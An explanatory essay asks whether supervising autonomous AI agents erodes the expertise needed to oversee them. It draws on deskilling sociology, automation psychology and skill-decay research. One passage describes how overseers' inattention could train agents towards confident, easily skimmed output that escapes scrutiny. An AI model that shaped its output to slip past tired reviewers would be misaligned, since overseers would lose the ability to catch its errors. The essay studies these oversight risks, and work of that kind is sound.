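# Does supervising autonomous AI agents erode the expertise needed to oversee them?

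## What is the worry about supervising AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor, with little human direction between steps. Programmers, lawyers and other professionals increasingly give agents work they used to do themselves, and spend their own time directing the agents and checking the results. The worry is that these professionals will gradually lose the knowledge they need to check the work, because they keep that knowledge largely by doing the work themselves. Regulators rely heavily on human oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for AI systems in high-risk uses.

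### A lawyer and an agent

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. Suppose an agent is drafting a contract for a manufacturer that is about to buy parts from a new supplier. Oversight covers everything the lawyer does, from setting the task to correcting the draft. The lawyer first tells the agent who the parties are, what the client will concede on price and liability, which of the firm's old contracts to start from, and what it must not do without asking, such as emailing the supplier. The agent then searches the firm's files, picks a precedent, writes a draft, compares it with the instructions and revises it. The lawyer can follow these steps on a screen or do other work. When the draft is ready, the lawyer reads it and checks for anything missing, such as a clause on who pays if the parts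 are faulty. If something is wrong, the lawyer stops the agent, sends it back with better instructions or rewrites the clause by hand.

Software developers already work much like this. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers each work on a task of their own for about 40 minutes with their usual agents, then had them diagram how they supervised. The researchers began with engineer Thomas Sheridan's five-stage model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, and ended with seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing by hand, and updating the developer's reusable guidance. They also studied online discussions, where some developers said they concentrated their effort on the plan and some said they had other agents do part of the supervising.

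*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more narrowly, as monitoring a system and intervening when it creates risk. This definition fits a tool that reads scans better than it fits an agent, whose overseer does much of the controlling in advance. But the paper adds that, to intervene, an overseer needs both the power to act and the understanding to see that action is needed, and the whole worry depends on this condition.

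Most of that understanding is domain competence, meaning knowledge and skill in the work itself rather than in operating the AI. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins make the same distinction in *The training crisis*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. They estimate that learning to write good instructions for an AI takes weeks or months of practice. Learning to judge whether a force majeure clause (which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent performance) is right for a particular deal and counterparty takes years of drafting clauses, sitting in negotiations and having a senior partner harshly critique the drafts. Roberts and Wilkins base these estimates on their own observations and offer no measurements.

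### Four links

The argument that supervision erodes expertise is a chain of four claims about cause and effect:

1. Delegating work to an agent reduces the overseer's practice in that work.
2. Less practice lowers the overseer's domain competence.
3. Lower domain competence worsens oversight performance, which is how well a person detects and corrects the AI's errors.
4. Worse oversight lets through errors that matter.

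Each of these can fail, even though it sounds like common sense. Delegation need not deprive the lawyer of practice. Someone who used to draft one contract a week and now reviews ten will see more contracts in six weeks than they used to see in a year. The lawyer does lose practice at drafting, which may or may not be the practice that oversight requires.

*Ontological deskilling* describes the usual account of what happens when practice stops, in which people who delegate a task to an automated system lose the repetition and correction that maintain their skill. This weakening through lack of use is called skill decay. How fast it happens has to be measured, and the rate may differ between spotting a growth in the bowel and drafting an indemnity.

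The step from competence to oversight is the easiest to skip. The World Economic Forum article skips it by taking as its test whether the human "could still do the job without the AI". That test measures unaided performance, and a person can be good at unaided work and bad at oversight, or the reverse. An excellent drafter may approve a fluent contract because the agent was right the last fifty times, even though the client's email on the next screen contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A junior who could never have drafted the contract may still notice that the price is wrong.

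Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, separates these questions and describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues that shows why this is necessary. Among nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students, those with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group during practice, but 17 percent lower on a later exam without it. Good work done with AI is therefore poor evidence of what a person can do alone. The two scores also don't measure whether the students could have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

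It is also unclear whether weaker oversight does any harm. The World Economic Forum article argues that capability and oversight risk rise together. It cites SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can repair real software faults. The best system fixed under 5 percent of them in 2023, and leading systems now fix well over 90 percent on a human-validated version. But better systems also leave fewer errors to catch. In an invented example, an early agent makes 100 serious errors in 1,000 contracts, and a sharp lawyer misses 20 of them. A later agent makes 10, and a rusty lawyer misses 8. The lawyer's catch rate falls from 80 percent to 20 percent, yet the clients are better off. The article's argument holds only if the remaining errors are worse or the agent's success tempts people to hand over riskier work. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the loss of skill itself.

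Studies of AI and skill usually provide evidence about only one step in the chain. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes two of the best-known studies. In one, endoscopists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before they got an AI tool that flags such growths. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of examinations done without the tool. The study measured the doctors' unaided performance, but did not test whether they would notice an error by the AI. They also were not supervising an agent, since they carried out the examinations themselves.

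In the other study, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task, let half of them use an AI assistant, and then quizzed them all on what they had learned. The engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, and the gap was especially large on questions about diagnosing errors in code. This is closer to oversight, because finding faults in code is much of the work of overseeing a coding agent. But the trial measured what people learned from one task, not whether they lost knowledge they already had.

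### Losing a skill, never gaining it, trading it

The word "deskilling" has two meanings, and arguments about AI conflate them. In sociology it means the removal of skill from a job, as when a job that involved drafting and reviewing is reduced to reviewing. In recent research on AI it usually means a person's loss of a skill they once had. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, treat the two as aligned, though a job can lose its skilled part while the person in it forgets nothing. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* uses a looser definition, under which clinicians need only have "reduced opportunities to exercise particular skills". By that definition, a lawyer who starts reviewing AI drafts instead of writing their own is deskilled immediately, before losing any ability. The evidence for personal loss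 in medicine was also thin at the time of Natali and colleagues' systematic review, whose 22 articles were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which the trainee would have learned it. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares it to learning to drive with the autopilot constantly on. It may be harder to spot than skill decay because a person who never had the skill shows no decline, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out in a discussion of medical training. The same paper finds no direct evidence so far of never-skilling in clinical trainees; the case rests on theories of learning and on signals from outside the clinic. The risk also continues after training, because a clinician with long general experience may have only a weak grasp of a particular presentation, which *Rethinking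 AI in clinical decision support* notes puts them in something like a beginner's position.

People may also trade one skill for another. Upskilling is a rise in the skill that a job requires or that a worker has, and a lawyer who stops drafting might become better at seeing risk across all of a client's contracts. *AI as Teammate* gives the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread. They never learned to operate without it and, according to the paper, do not need to. But surgeons sometimes have to abandon a keyhole operation midway and open the patient up, and then they need the skill they never learned. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, describes "differently skilled" people, whose strength lies in bringing context and judgement to their work with AI, but includes only those who already have the foundations of the profession.

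Where the loss occurs matters as much as its kind. A single lawyer may lose skill through lack of practice. An occupation may lose skill because customers reorganise the work. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that this is happening to freelancers, who build their skills mainly through paid jobs and depend on what clients choose to offer. In organisations, Gaube and colleagues note, several people often share oversight, so that a front-line doctor checks single results while a senior radiologist audits them. A law firm whose reviewers are out of practice might therefore be safe enough if one partner still drafts every week and samples the agents' output. But a firm can also lose its competence without any employee forgetting anything, if its old drafters retire and its recruits never learned to draft.

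### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and ask for approval so often that people stop attending to what they approve. The overseer loses track of what the system is doing and becomes slow to take over, while the skills needed to do so go unused. This leaves the overseer least prepared for the cases that most need a human, which are rare and require deep familiarity with the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about automation in 1983, and Anthropic, in a survey of its own staff, called the problem a "paradox of supervision" because supervising AI requires skills that relying on it weakens.

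The worry covers two kinds of decline, in attention and in domain competence. Rest or a change of task can restore a reviewer's attention but not lost competence, so a well-rested reviewer who no longer knows the work will still overlook a missing clause.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless oversight could also affect how AI systems are trained. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve or reject what they do. A tired overseer may approve a doubtful plan because it reads well, when an alert one would not. If developers count such approvals as success, training can push the system towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop. They support it with related findings, such as users' preference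 for models that flatter them, but cite no case in which someone has observed the whole loop. They also note that developers are shifting towards feedback from other AI systems, which they take as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem. But this shift would also weaken the loop, because a model that learns less from human approvals learns less from careless ones.

Much of the evidence they cite concerns people who use AI, not people who supervise agents. It includes the Polish colonoscopy study, research on critical thinking among users of AI tools, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also use the essay study, together with self-reports of declining attention, to answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Older research on operators of automated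 systems does concern supervision, but of machines much less open-ended than agents.

A 2026 study by Shipi Dhanorkar, Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu comes closest to the thesis. It looked at experienced developers who oversee coding agents, and found that they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts could let errors through, but they do not show that overseeing agents made the developers worse at it. Showing that would require measuring how many of an agent's errors the same people catch before and after a long period of supervising, and comparing them with others who kept doing the work by hand.

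People who doubt the worry, or think it manageable, have three main replies. Some say that as machines take over routine work, people will move to harder judgements and build their skills there. The management researcher Janet Rafner sets this as a goal, to "move up the value chain", in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM. Others say that overseers do not need to be able to do the work themselves, just as a theatre critic does not need to be able to act. Others accept that unused skills fade but say that training can preserve them, as it does for pilots who regularly fly without the autopilot.

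## What does the sociology of work say about skill and control?

Sociologists have argued for half a century about whether employers use new technology to take skill out of work. Most of the argument goes back to Harry Braverman, an American socialist and former coppersmith. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) argued that most people's jobs were coming to require less skill because managers were taking the thinking out of them. Most social scientists in the decades after the Second World War had thought that modern industry needed ever more skilled workers.

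### How the thinking left the workshop

An employer who hires a machinist for a day buys the machinist's capacity to work. The amount of work the employer gets isn't fixed, and it depends partly on who knows how to do the work. If only the machinist knows how best to cut a part, then in practice the machinist also decides how long the cutting takes. Braverman takes this point from Marx and treats management as the employer's attempt to get that decision back.

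His main example is Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management". A machinist in the 1880s started from a drawing and chose everything else, including the tool, the depth of the cut and the speed of the lathe. Taylor counted twelve variables in the cutting alone. He began testing them at the Midvale Steel Company in 1880 and continued for 26 years, running between 30,000 and 50,000 tests. It was very difficult to hold eleven variables constant while he changed the twelfth. He condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job. From then on, his machinists had to follow instructions based on the tests instead of their own judgement.

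Braverman finds three principles in this. Managers first gather workers' knowledge and turn it into rules. They then move planning from the workshop to an office, which Braverman calls the separation of conception from execution. Once only managers understand the work, they can dictate each step, including the method and the time allowed.

The split also makes labour cheaper, as the mathematician Charles Babbage explained in 1832. Suppose one hour of a machinist's eight-hour day takes real skill. An employer who gives the whole job to one person pays the skilled rate for all eight hours, but one who divides the job can pay that rate for one hour and a labourer's rate for the other seven. Taylor wrote openly that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

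A job can lose its skill without any worker forgetting anything. Braverman notes that many of the people who took the simplified jobs came from farms and had never been machinists, so they had no lathe skills to lose. Some of them were better paid than before. Over a few generations, he argues, people's standard for skill also fell, until a job that took six months to learn seemed impressive, where a craft apprenticeship had commonly taken four to seven years.

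Braverman's theory is about jobs and occupations, so we can't use it to predict whether a lawyer who stops drafting will get worse at it. It is more useful for explaining how a whole occupation can lose its competence as its members retire.

### Did jobs lose skill?

Taylor's books are good evidence of what some managers wanted, but critics doubted that managers in general achieved it. In *The Deskilling Controversy*, Attewell (1987) attacked Braverman's theory, evidence and method, using the computerisation of clerical work as the main example. In a study of the insurance industry, Attewell found that some jobs lost skill and others gained it when insurers brought in computers, and that gains were more common.

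Case studies of a single occupation can also mislead. Suppose an insurer has twenty clerks and retitles the five who handle difficult claims "claims analysts", without changing anyone's work. The average clerk now does simpler work than before, so a researcher who studies clerks will report deskilling. *The Upgrading and Downgrading of Occupations* (1988) makes this kind of objection to the deskilling literature, which tends to ignore variation within occupations and changes in their boundaries. When both are considered, the evidence that clerical work had been downgraded is better explained by a redefinition of status.

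*Deciphering Prometheus* (Spenner, 1983) found that conclusions about skill trends depended heavily on the type of study. Case studies showed skill rising in some places and falling in others, while studies of the whole economy showed little net change in the preceding years. Spenner reviewed the American research again in 1988, and *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* (Adler, 2004) cites that review for the conclusion that skill requirements had risen modestly. The two findings differ, but neither fits well with a theory of general decline in skill.

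In *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, Adler (1990) had earlier offered a way to reconcile the two types of study. Adler argues that employers under pressure to cut costs often reduce the skill required in particular jobs, sometimes against their own long-term interest, while the mix of jobs in the economy shifts towards more skilled work. Between 1900 and 1970, farm labourers and their foremen fell from 17.7 percent of employed Americans to 1.3 percent, while professional and technical workers rose from 4.3 percent to 14.5 percent. Adler scored each occupation by the schooling it required and found that the average rose from 10.3 years to 11.2.

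But Adler used the skill ratings of 1950 for both years. The calculation therefore assumes that a clerk in 1900 and a clerk in 1970 did equally skilled work, which Braverman denied. Adler relies on Spenner's reviews to fill this gap. Braverman also had a good objection to the occupational categories. In the 1930s a census official, Alba Edwards, created a category of "operatives" for people who tended machines, and people took it to mean semi-skilled. So when trucks replaced horses, drivers moved up from unskilled to semi-skilled, although managing a team of horses is hardly easier than driving a truck. Farm labourers ranked at the bottom, although many could plough, milk, mend fences and put up buildings. Their disappearance is one of the largest shifts in Adler's figures. Adler accepts some truth in this objection, but says it would take "a huge effort of imagination" to turn the whole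 shift into deskilling.

Researchers can avoid relying on the categories by asking people about their own jobs. Handel (2000), in *Trends In Direct Measures Of Job Skill Requirements*, used American surveys from 1969 to 1985 that did this. In 1969 a quarter of workers said that their job needed eight years of schooling or less. That share fell sharply, and the required education rose both across the economy and within broad occupational groups, fastest among craft, service and less skilled manual workers. Spitz-Oener (2006) similarly found that occupations in West Germany required more complex skills than they had in 1979, and that the change was greatest in those that computerised quickly. These findings are stronger evidence against Braverman's theory than Adler's averages are, because the theory predicts that skill declines within occupations.

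In Michael Handel's surveys, people also estimated how long an average person would need to learn their job. The typical answer was between six and eight months, and it hardly changed between 1976 and 1985, while required schooling rose. About a quarter of jobs took less than a month to learn. This is consistent with Braverman's argument that the work itself had not become harder and that employers asked for diplomas because so many applicants had them.

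It is hard to say which question deserves more trust. Handel checked both by comparing the answers the same people gave two years apart. Among those who had moved to a different occupation and industry, the answers about schooling still correlated at 0.51, which suggests that some people were partly reporting their own education. The answers about learning time had less of this problem but were noisier, with a correlation of only 0.60 among people who had stayed in the same job. Even the measure more favourable to Braverman only partly supports him, because it stayed flat rather than declining.

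Adler's 2004 chapter has another argument against the diploma explanation. The share of American 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6 percent in 1900 to over 80 percent by the end of the century, and employers kept paying more for educated workers. That would be difficult to explain if schooling only sorted applicants, so some of the rise in education must have met a real need.

### What his defenders say

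Braverman's defenders think his critics have refuted a cruder argument than the one he made. According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital*, many readers reduce his argument to the claim that capitalism steadily makes work simpler, which he himself called too simple. Satomi Mikamoto, in an issue of the Marxist journal New Proposals (2026) devoted to Braverman, argues that his real subject was the transfer of knowledge from workers to employers, which need not leave everyone equally unskilled. His book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* also covered much more than skill, and *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis* (2015) traces how the debate narrowed to skill and neglected other subjects, such as the state and the class structure.

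The text partly supports them. In the last chapter, Braverman grants that the average scientific content of work has risen, but he makes a strong objection to relying on that average. If engineers gain knowledge and machine operators lose it, the average can rise while most people understand less of what they are doing.

Handel tested the claim of polarisation and found the reverse, since differences in required education narrowed in every occupational group in almost every period. To compare the surveys, however, Handel had to merge everything from a high-school diploma to some college into one level, so the analysis could have missed a split within that large middle group. The defenders also pass over Braverman's claim of an "incessant lowering of the working class as a whole", which is much bolder than polarisation and which the American evidence doesn't support. His account of how a manager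 can take the skill out of a particular job is much better supported. Adler accepts that this happens, and the case studies contain plenty of examples.

### Skill, and the freedom to use it

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "skill". Spenner separates two of its meanings, the complexity of the work and the worker's control over it, which can move in opposite directions. A programmer who moves from a small website to a bank's payment system takes on more complex work, but someone else may already have decided the design, the tools and the deadline. Years of schooling and months of training measure complexity. Braverman cared at least as much about control, so much of the evidence against him addresses only part of his argument.

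There is also a little evidence on control. Adler reports a 1967 survey by Eva Mueller that included 170 American workers who had kept the same job for five years and had seen their machines change. Of these, 53 percent said the job now took more skill and 7 percent said it took less. Asked about their influence on the work, 48 percent said it had grown and 5 percent said it had shrunk. The sample leaves out workers whose jobs the new machines had simplified so much that employers replaced them with lower-paid workers, so it is limited as evidence against Braverman, though the results appear to contradict him. As Adler acknowledges, the figures probably make the change look better than it was.

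Adler would rather drop autonomy as a measure. In the 2004 chapter, Adler argues that it reflects nostalgia for the independent craftsman, while modern work depends on people working together, sometimes under compulsion and sometimes as collaborators. That is a fair point about what makes work good or modern, but autonomy still matters for oversight because it includes the power to intervene. A reviewer may know that a contract drafted by an agent is missing a clause but have no authority to hold it back, or may not have time to read far enough to notice. Making the reviewer's job more complex would not solve either problem.

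People also confuse the skill a job requires with the skill a person has. Handel (1999), in *Is There a Skills Crisis?*, recalls that American experts worried in the 1970s about a glut of educated workers with too little to do, and in the 1980s about a shortage of skill, though most of the workers were the same people. The demands of jobs had risen fairly steadily since the early 1960s. With AI agents, a more troubling possibility is that a job could require more skill while the people doing it lose theirs. An employer might truthfully say that reviewing an agent's contracts takes more judgement than drafting them did, even while the reviewers' own judgement is getting weaker.

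Handel credits Spenner with separating changes in skill within jobs from changes in the mix of jobs. If a law firm cuts a hundred junior drafting posts and keeps ten senior reviewers, the average skill of its jobs rises even though nobody has learned anything. That average would not measure whether the ten reviewers can still catch a bad clause.

### Other ways to control people

The economist Andrew Friedman objected in 1977 that Braverman had mistaken one management strategy for managerial authority itself. Braverman makes it sound as though employers can control workers only by taking away their knowledge. Friedman called this strategy direct control. Managers who use it supervise closely, threaten workers, and leave them as little discretion as they can. Under the alternative, responsible autonomy, managers give workers status and room to make decisions, and count on them to make them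 in the firm's interest. Managers tend to use responsible autonomy with workers who are hard to replace.

In *Contested Terrain* (1979), Richard Edwards distinguished three types of control over workers by their source. Under simple control, a boss gives orders in person. Under technical control, the machinery controls the work, as when the speed of an assembly line sets everyone's pace. Bureaucratic control works through written rules, job descriptions and promotion ladders, so orders appear to come from company policy rather than a person.

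Michael Burawoy wanted to know why people work as hard as they do when nobody is forcing them. He took a job as a machine operator in an engine factory near Chicago and described it in *Manufacturing Consent*, also from 1979. The operators were on piece rates, and they treated beating the quota as a game, which they called "making out". It passed the time and earned them the respect of their workmates. Playing also meant accepting the rules, since one can't play a game and dispute its rules at the same time. Burawoy thought Braverman had missed this by looking only at the objective side of work and not at how workers experience it.

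### Who plans when an agent does the work?

A person who manages agents seems to have regained the control over planning that Taylor's machinists lost. The developer decides what to build and the agent writes the code. On this view, the developer has taken the role of the planning office and the agent that of the workshop, which reverses the process Braverman described.

This is partly true. Park and colleagues found that some developers put most of their effort into the plan, and those developers are doing conception in Braverman's sense. But agents plan too. A developer can ask for a refund button on a checkout page and leave the agent to work out which files to change, in what order, and how to test the result. The developer has then chosen the goal but not the method. Taylor's machinist also had a goal, in the form of a drawing, but Taylor took over the choice of method. A developer who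 only glances at the agent's plan before approving it has handed over much of the conception along with the execution.

Mikamoto argues that this is already happening in Japanese factories. The drinks company Kirin, where training a professional brewer takes a decade or more, interviewed skilled workers at each factory and built their know-how into an AI system that plans production. This closely follows Taylor's first principle. Mikamoto concludes that AI takes over the manager's planning as well as the worker's knowledge, which it now absorbs automatically as data. The Kirin example doesn't show automatic absorption, though, since the company had to ask its brewers what they knew. The account also relies on company announcements and press reports, which don't show whether anyone at Kirin can still tell when the system's plan is bad. And the system only plans production, which makes it much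 narrower than an autonomous agent.

Taylor needed 26 years and a great deal of steel to turn the knowledge in a machine shop into rules. The developers in Park and colleagues' study do something similar with their own knowledge when they update the reusable guidance that their agents follow. Each correction they write down turns a piece of their judgement into a rule, which makes the next task easier to supervise. It may also make the developer easier to replace, if the employer owns the guidance and a less experienced person can work from it.

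Adler's more hopeful history is a weaker guide to AI agents than it looks. Adler expected automation to keep raising skill, partly because engineers automate the simple parts of a job first and leave people the hard ones. In 1990 Adler could reasonably add that the intellectual and creative parts of skilled work were far beyond any machine. That is no longer true, so although employers may still need more skilled people as agents improve, the record of the twentieth century doesn't guarantee it.

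The employer also helps set the pace. If a law firm expects its reviewer to approve ten contracts in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 48 minutes for each, whatever it contains. The reviewer may have full authority to reject a draft but too little time to read it properly. Braverman would recognise this arrangement, because Taylor's instructions also specified the exact time allowed. He notes that the lower ranks of supervisors in Taylor's system often worked as blindly as the people under them. A reviewer who checks an agent's work against a list, at a speed someone else has chosen, is closer to one of those supervisors than to the staff of the planning office.

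Friedman, Edwards and Burawoy wrote about the workplaces of the 1970s, but their work helps describe the range of possibilities for supervising agents. Experienced developers who choose their own tools and answer for the result have something like responsible autonomy, and on Friedman's account they will keep it for as long as they are hard to replace. A firm that logs every approval and times the work has moved to direct control. Unlike an assembly line, an agent can wait for an answer, but if the firm treats a waiting agent as wasted money, the queue of requests will set the pace much as the line did. Burawoy's study of operators suggests that the firm may not even need to insist, because a developer who enjoys keeping five agents busy at once could end up reading less carefully than any manager would dare to ask.

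Managing agents can reverse Braverman's pattern or repeat it. A better guide than the job title is whether the overseer can change the agent's method, refuse its work and take longer over a difficult case. Babbage's reasoning adds another test: if employers start to fill these posts with lower-paid, less trained people, they have taken skill out of the job, even if they emphasise judgement when advertising it.

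Even an overseer who keeps all of these powers has a problem that Taylor noticed in employers. He complained that they judged how much work a man could do in a day partly from their own experience at the trade, which had "frequently grown hazy with age". Taylor's planning office used a stopwatch and thousands of tests instead of relying on anyone's memory of the work. A lawyer who has stopped drafting has no such measurements for contracts and must judge the agent's work with whatever knowledge is left.

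## Does watching a machine keep a skill alive?

How much knowledge that lawyer keeps depends partly on whether checking an agent's drafts counts as practice. Psychologists faced the same question decades before AI agents existed. In chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, people who had once controlled a process by hand were watching a computer control it and had to step in if it failed.

### The jobs that designers leave behind

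Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how people end up in this position. A designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators get whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an odd collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. Usually they have to monitor the system and take over when it isn't working.

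Taking over requires practice that watching doesn't provide. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, such as a higher temperature, with only a few actions. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the temperature swings around the target. After years of only monitoring, a once-experienced operator may be a beginner again. The swings also make faults harder to diagnose, because they might come from a fault in the plant or from the operator turning a valve too far. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

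Operators also lose their knowledge of the process. People recall most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. A classroom course cannot easily replace this knowledge, because people develop it by acting and seeing whether their actions worked. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand. Later generations would not have those skills, so a plant could run safely for many years after automation and become dangerous only when its older operators retired.

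Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people lost attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happened. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice if it breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that companies install computers to make decisions faster and better than people can, so operators can't check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it isn't obvious why human judgement should be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough to make the decisions.

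Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Doing so broke the rules but kept the operators in practice. Operators of a system that often needs help get a similar benefit because they regularly have to think about the process. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. The same could happen with AI agents. A lawyer who corrects one draft in three gets regular practice, but would get almost none if only one in three hundred needed correcting.

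*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on other people's studies. Bainbridge did not track operators over time to measure their loss of skill. The comparison with agents is also limited because someone reviewing a contract usually has time to think, unlike someone flying an aircraft. Bainbridge judged people to be impressive problem solvers when they had time, but less effective when they didn't.

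### Inattention and lost skill

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, begins with an accident in which two things went wrong. The pilots of an Airbus A321 were returning to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather and decided to fly the approach by hand, while still following the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. They had not selected its approach mode, so it did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. When they realised this, they turned the display off while they still had enough distance to recover, but the pilot could not hold a steady approach using the basic instruments. The aircraft lost too much speed, landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators judged the pilot's manual flying skill inadequate.

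The pilots missed the descent through a failure of attention. This resembles automation bias, since they accepted the display's guidance when their other instruments would have contradicted it. Psychologists also describe complacency, which means checking a system less because it has worked well so far, and being out of the loop, which means losing track of what the system is doing. The pilots' later failure to hold the approach was one of skill, because by then they knew there was a problem and had taken control.

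People can lose track of an automated task without losing any skill. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes an experiment in which people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. When the program failed, people with a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The effect was weaker when they had kept more control of the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that automation had led people to process information passively rather than actively. A laboratory experiment is too short for an established skill to fade, so the delay must have come from what people were keeping track of at the time.

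Bainbridge made the same distinction between long-term knowledge and "working storage", the operator's picture of what the plant is currently doing. Operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift of manual control to build up that picture. A monitor who has lost it can recover it in about the same time, but long-term knowledge takes much longer to rebuild.

A researcher can distinguish a lapse of attention from a lack of domain competence by testing the reviewer under conditions that make inattention unlikely. Suppose a lawyer approves a contract in which the agent has left out a clause on faulty parts. The researcher could give the lawyer a similar draft after a good night's sleep, with all the client's instructions, a whole afternoon and a warning that something important is missing. If the lawyer now finds the gap, the earlier problem was attention, and if not, the problem is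 domain competence. Failing this test wouldn't by itself show that the lawyer had lost the skill, because the lawyer may never have had it.

An unannounced error in the middle of ordinary work is a better measure of oversight performance, but it tests attention and competence together. When a supervisor misses the error, the firm can't tell from that alone which of the two failed, and it has to know that to fix the problem.

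Being out of the loop and losing competence also matter differently for different kinds of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes control from a failing system, from error detection, in which a person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. A pilot who is out of the loop at handover may have only seconds to catch up, while a lawyer checking a finished draft can reread the client's emails. So for much of the work that people give to agents, being out of the loop may be a smaller problem than lost competence.

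### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. In a typical study, people learned a skill, took a test, stopped using the skill and took the test again. Arthur and colleagues measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. In their summary, the loss grows from almost nothing within a day to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. After a loss of that size, the average person would score below about 92 percent of people who had just finished training.

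That sounds like a steady decline, but the detailed results, which use 178 of the data points, are erratic.

| Time without use | Average loss, in standard deviations | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | about 0 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
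| More than 365 days | 1.27 | 3 |

People seem to have lost less after two months than after one week. The likely reason is that the studies with long gaps tested different tasks from those with short gaps, so the rows don't follow one skill as it fades. Arthur and colleagues report a correlation of -0.51 between the length of the gap and the change in skill, but nearly all of it comes from the first row. Without that row, the correlation is about -0.07. (The figure for more than a year is also lower here than in the paper's summary, and it comes from only three results.)

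Later research hasn't produced a simple rate either. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* covered 111 effects from training relevant to workplaces and found a much smaller average loss, 0.38 standard deviations, and again no clear linear relationship with time. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which collected 1,344 effects from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews used a modest number of studies, most of them with short gaps. So there is good evidence that unused skills fade, but not for any general figure for how much a professional loses per year.

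Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones, such as problem solving and decision making. The larger loss is more relevant to people who oversee agents, since most of the skills they need are cognitive. People lost less when tests only required them to recognise something (0.85) than when they had to recall it (0.96). Reviewing a contract is closer to recognition than drafting one is, so a reviewer's skill might last a little longer than a drafter's. But the difference is small, and it may not help a reviewer notice a missing clause, because there is nothing on the page to recognise.

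These figures probably overstate the loss for an experienced professional. Laboratory studies supplied 88 percent of the results, and their participants had usually learned a task recently and then stopped doing it completely. A lawyer who supervises an agent still works with contracts every day. If she has drafted them for twenty years, she has also practised far beyond basic competence, which earlier reviews considered one of the best protections against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues could hardly test this, because 83 percent of their results had no information about such extra practice.

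Losing a skill also matters less if people can quickly regain it. The meta-analysis did not cover relearning, but psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. Armed forces rely on this when they call up reservists and expect them to need only a short refresher. If a week of drafting would restore a lawyer's skill, the firm loses a week, provided somebody notices the problem before a bad contract goes out. Faster relearning does not help a junior who never learned to draft.

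### What happens to pilots

Airline pilots are a better comparison than laboratory volunteers, because they are highly trained and have supervised automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flying hours, and they flew with different amounts of automation. A second pilot beside them carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

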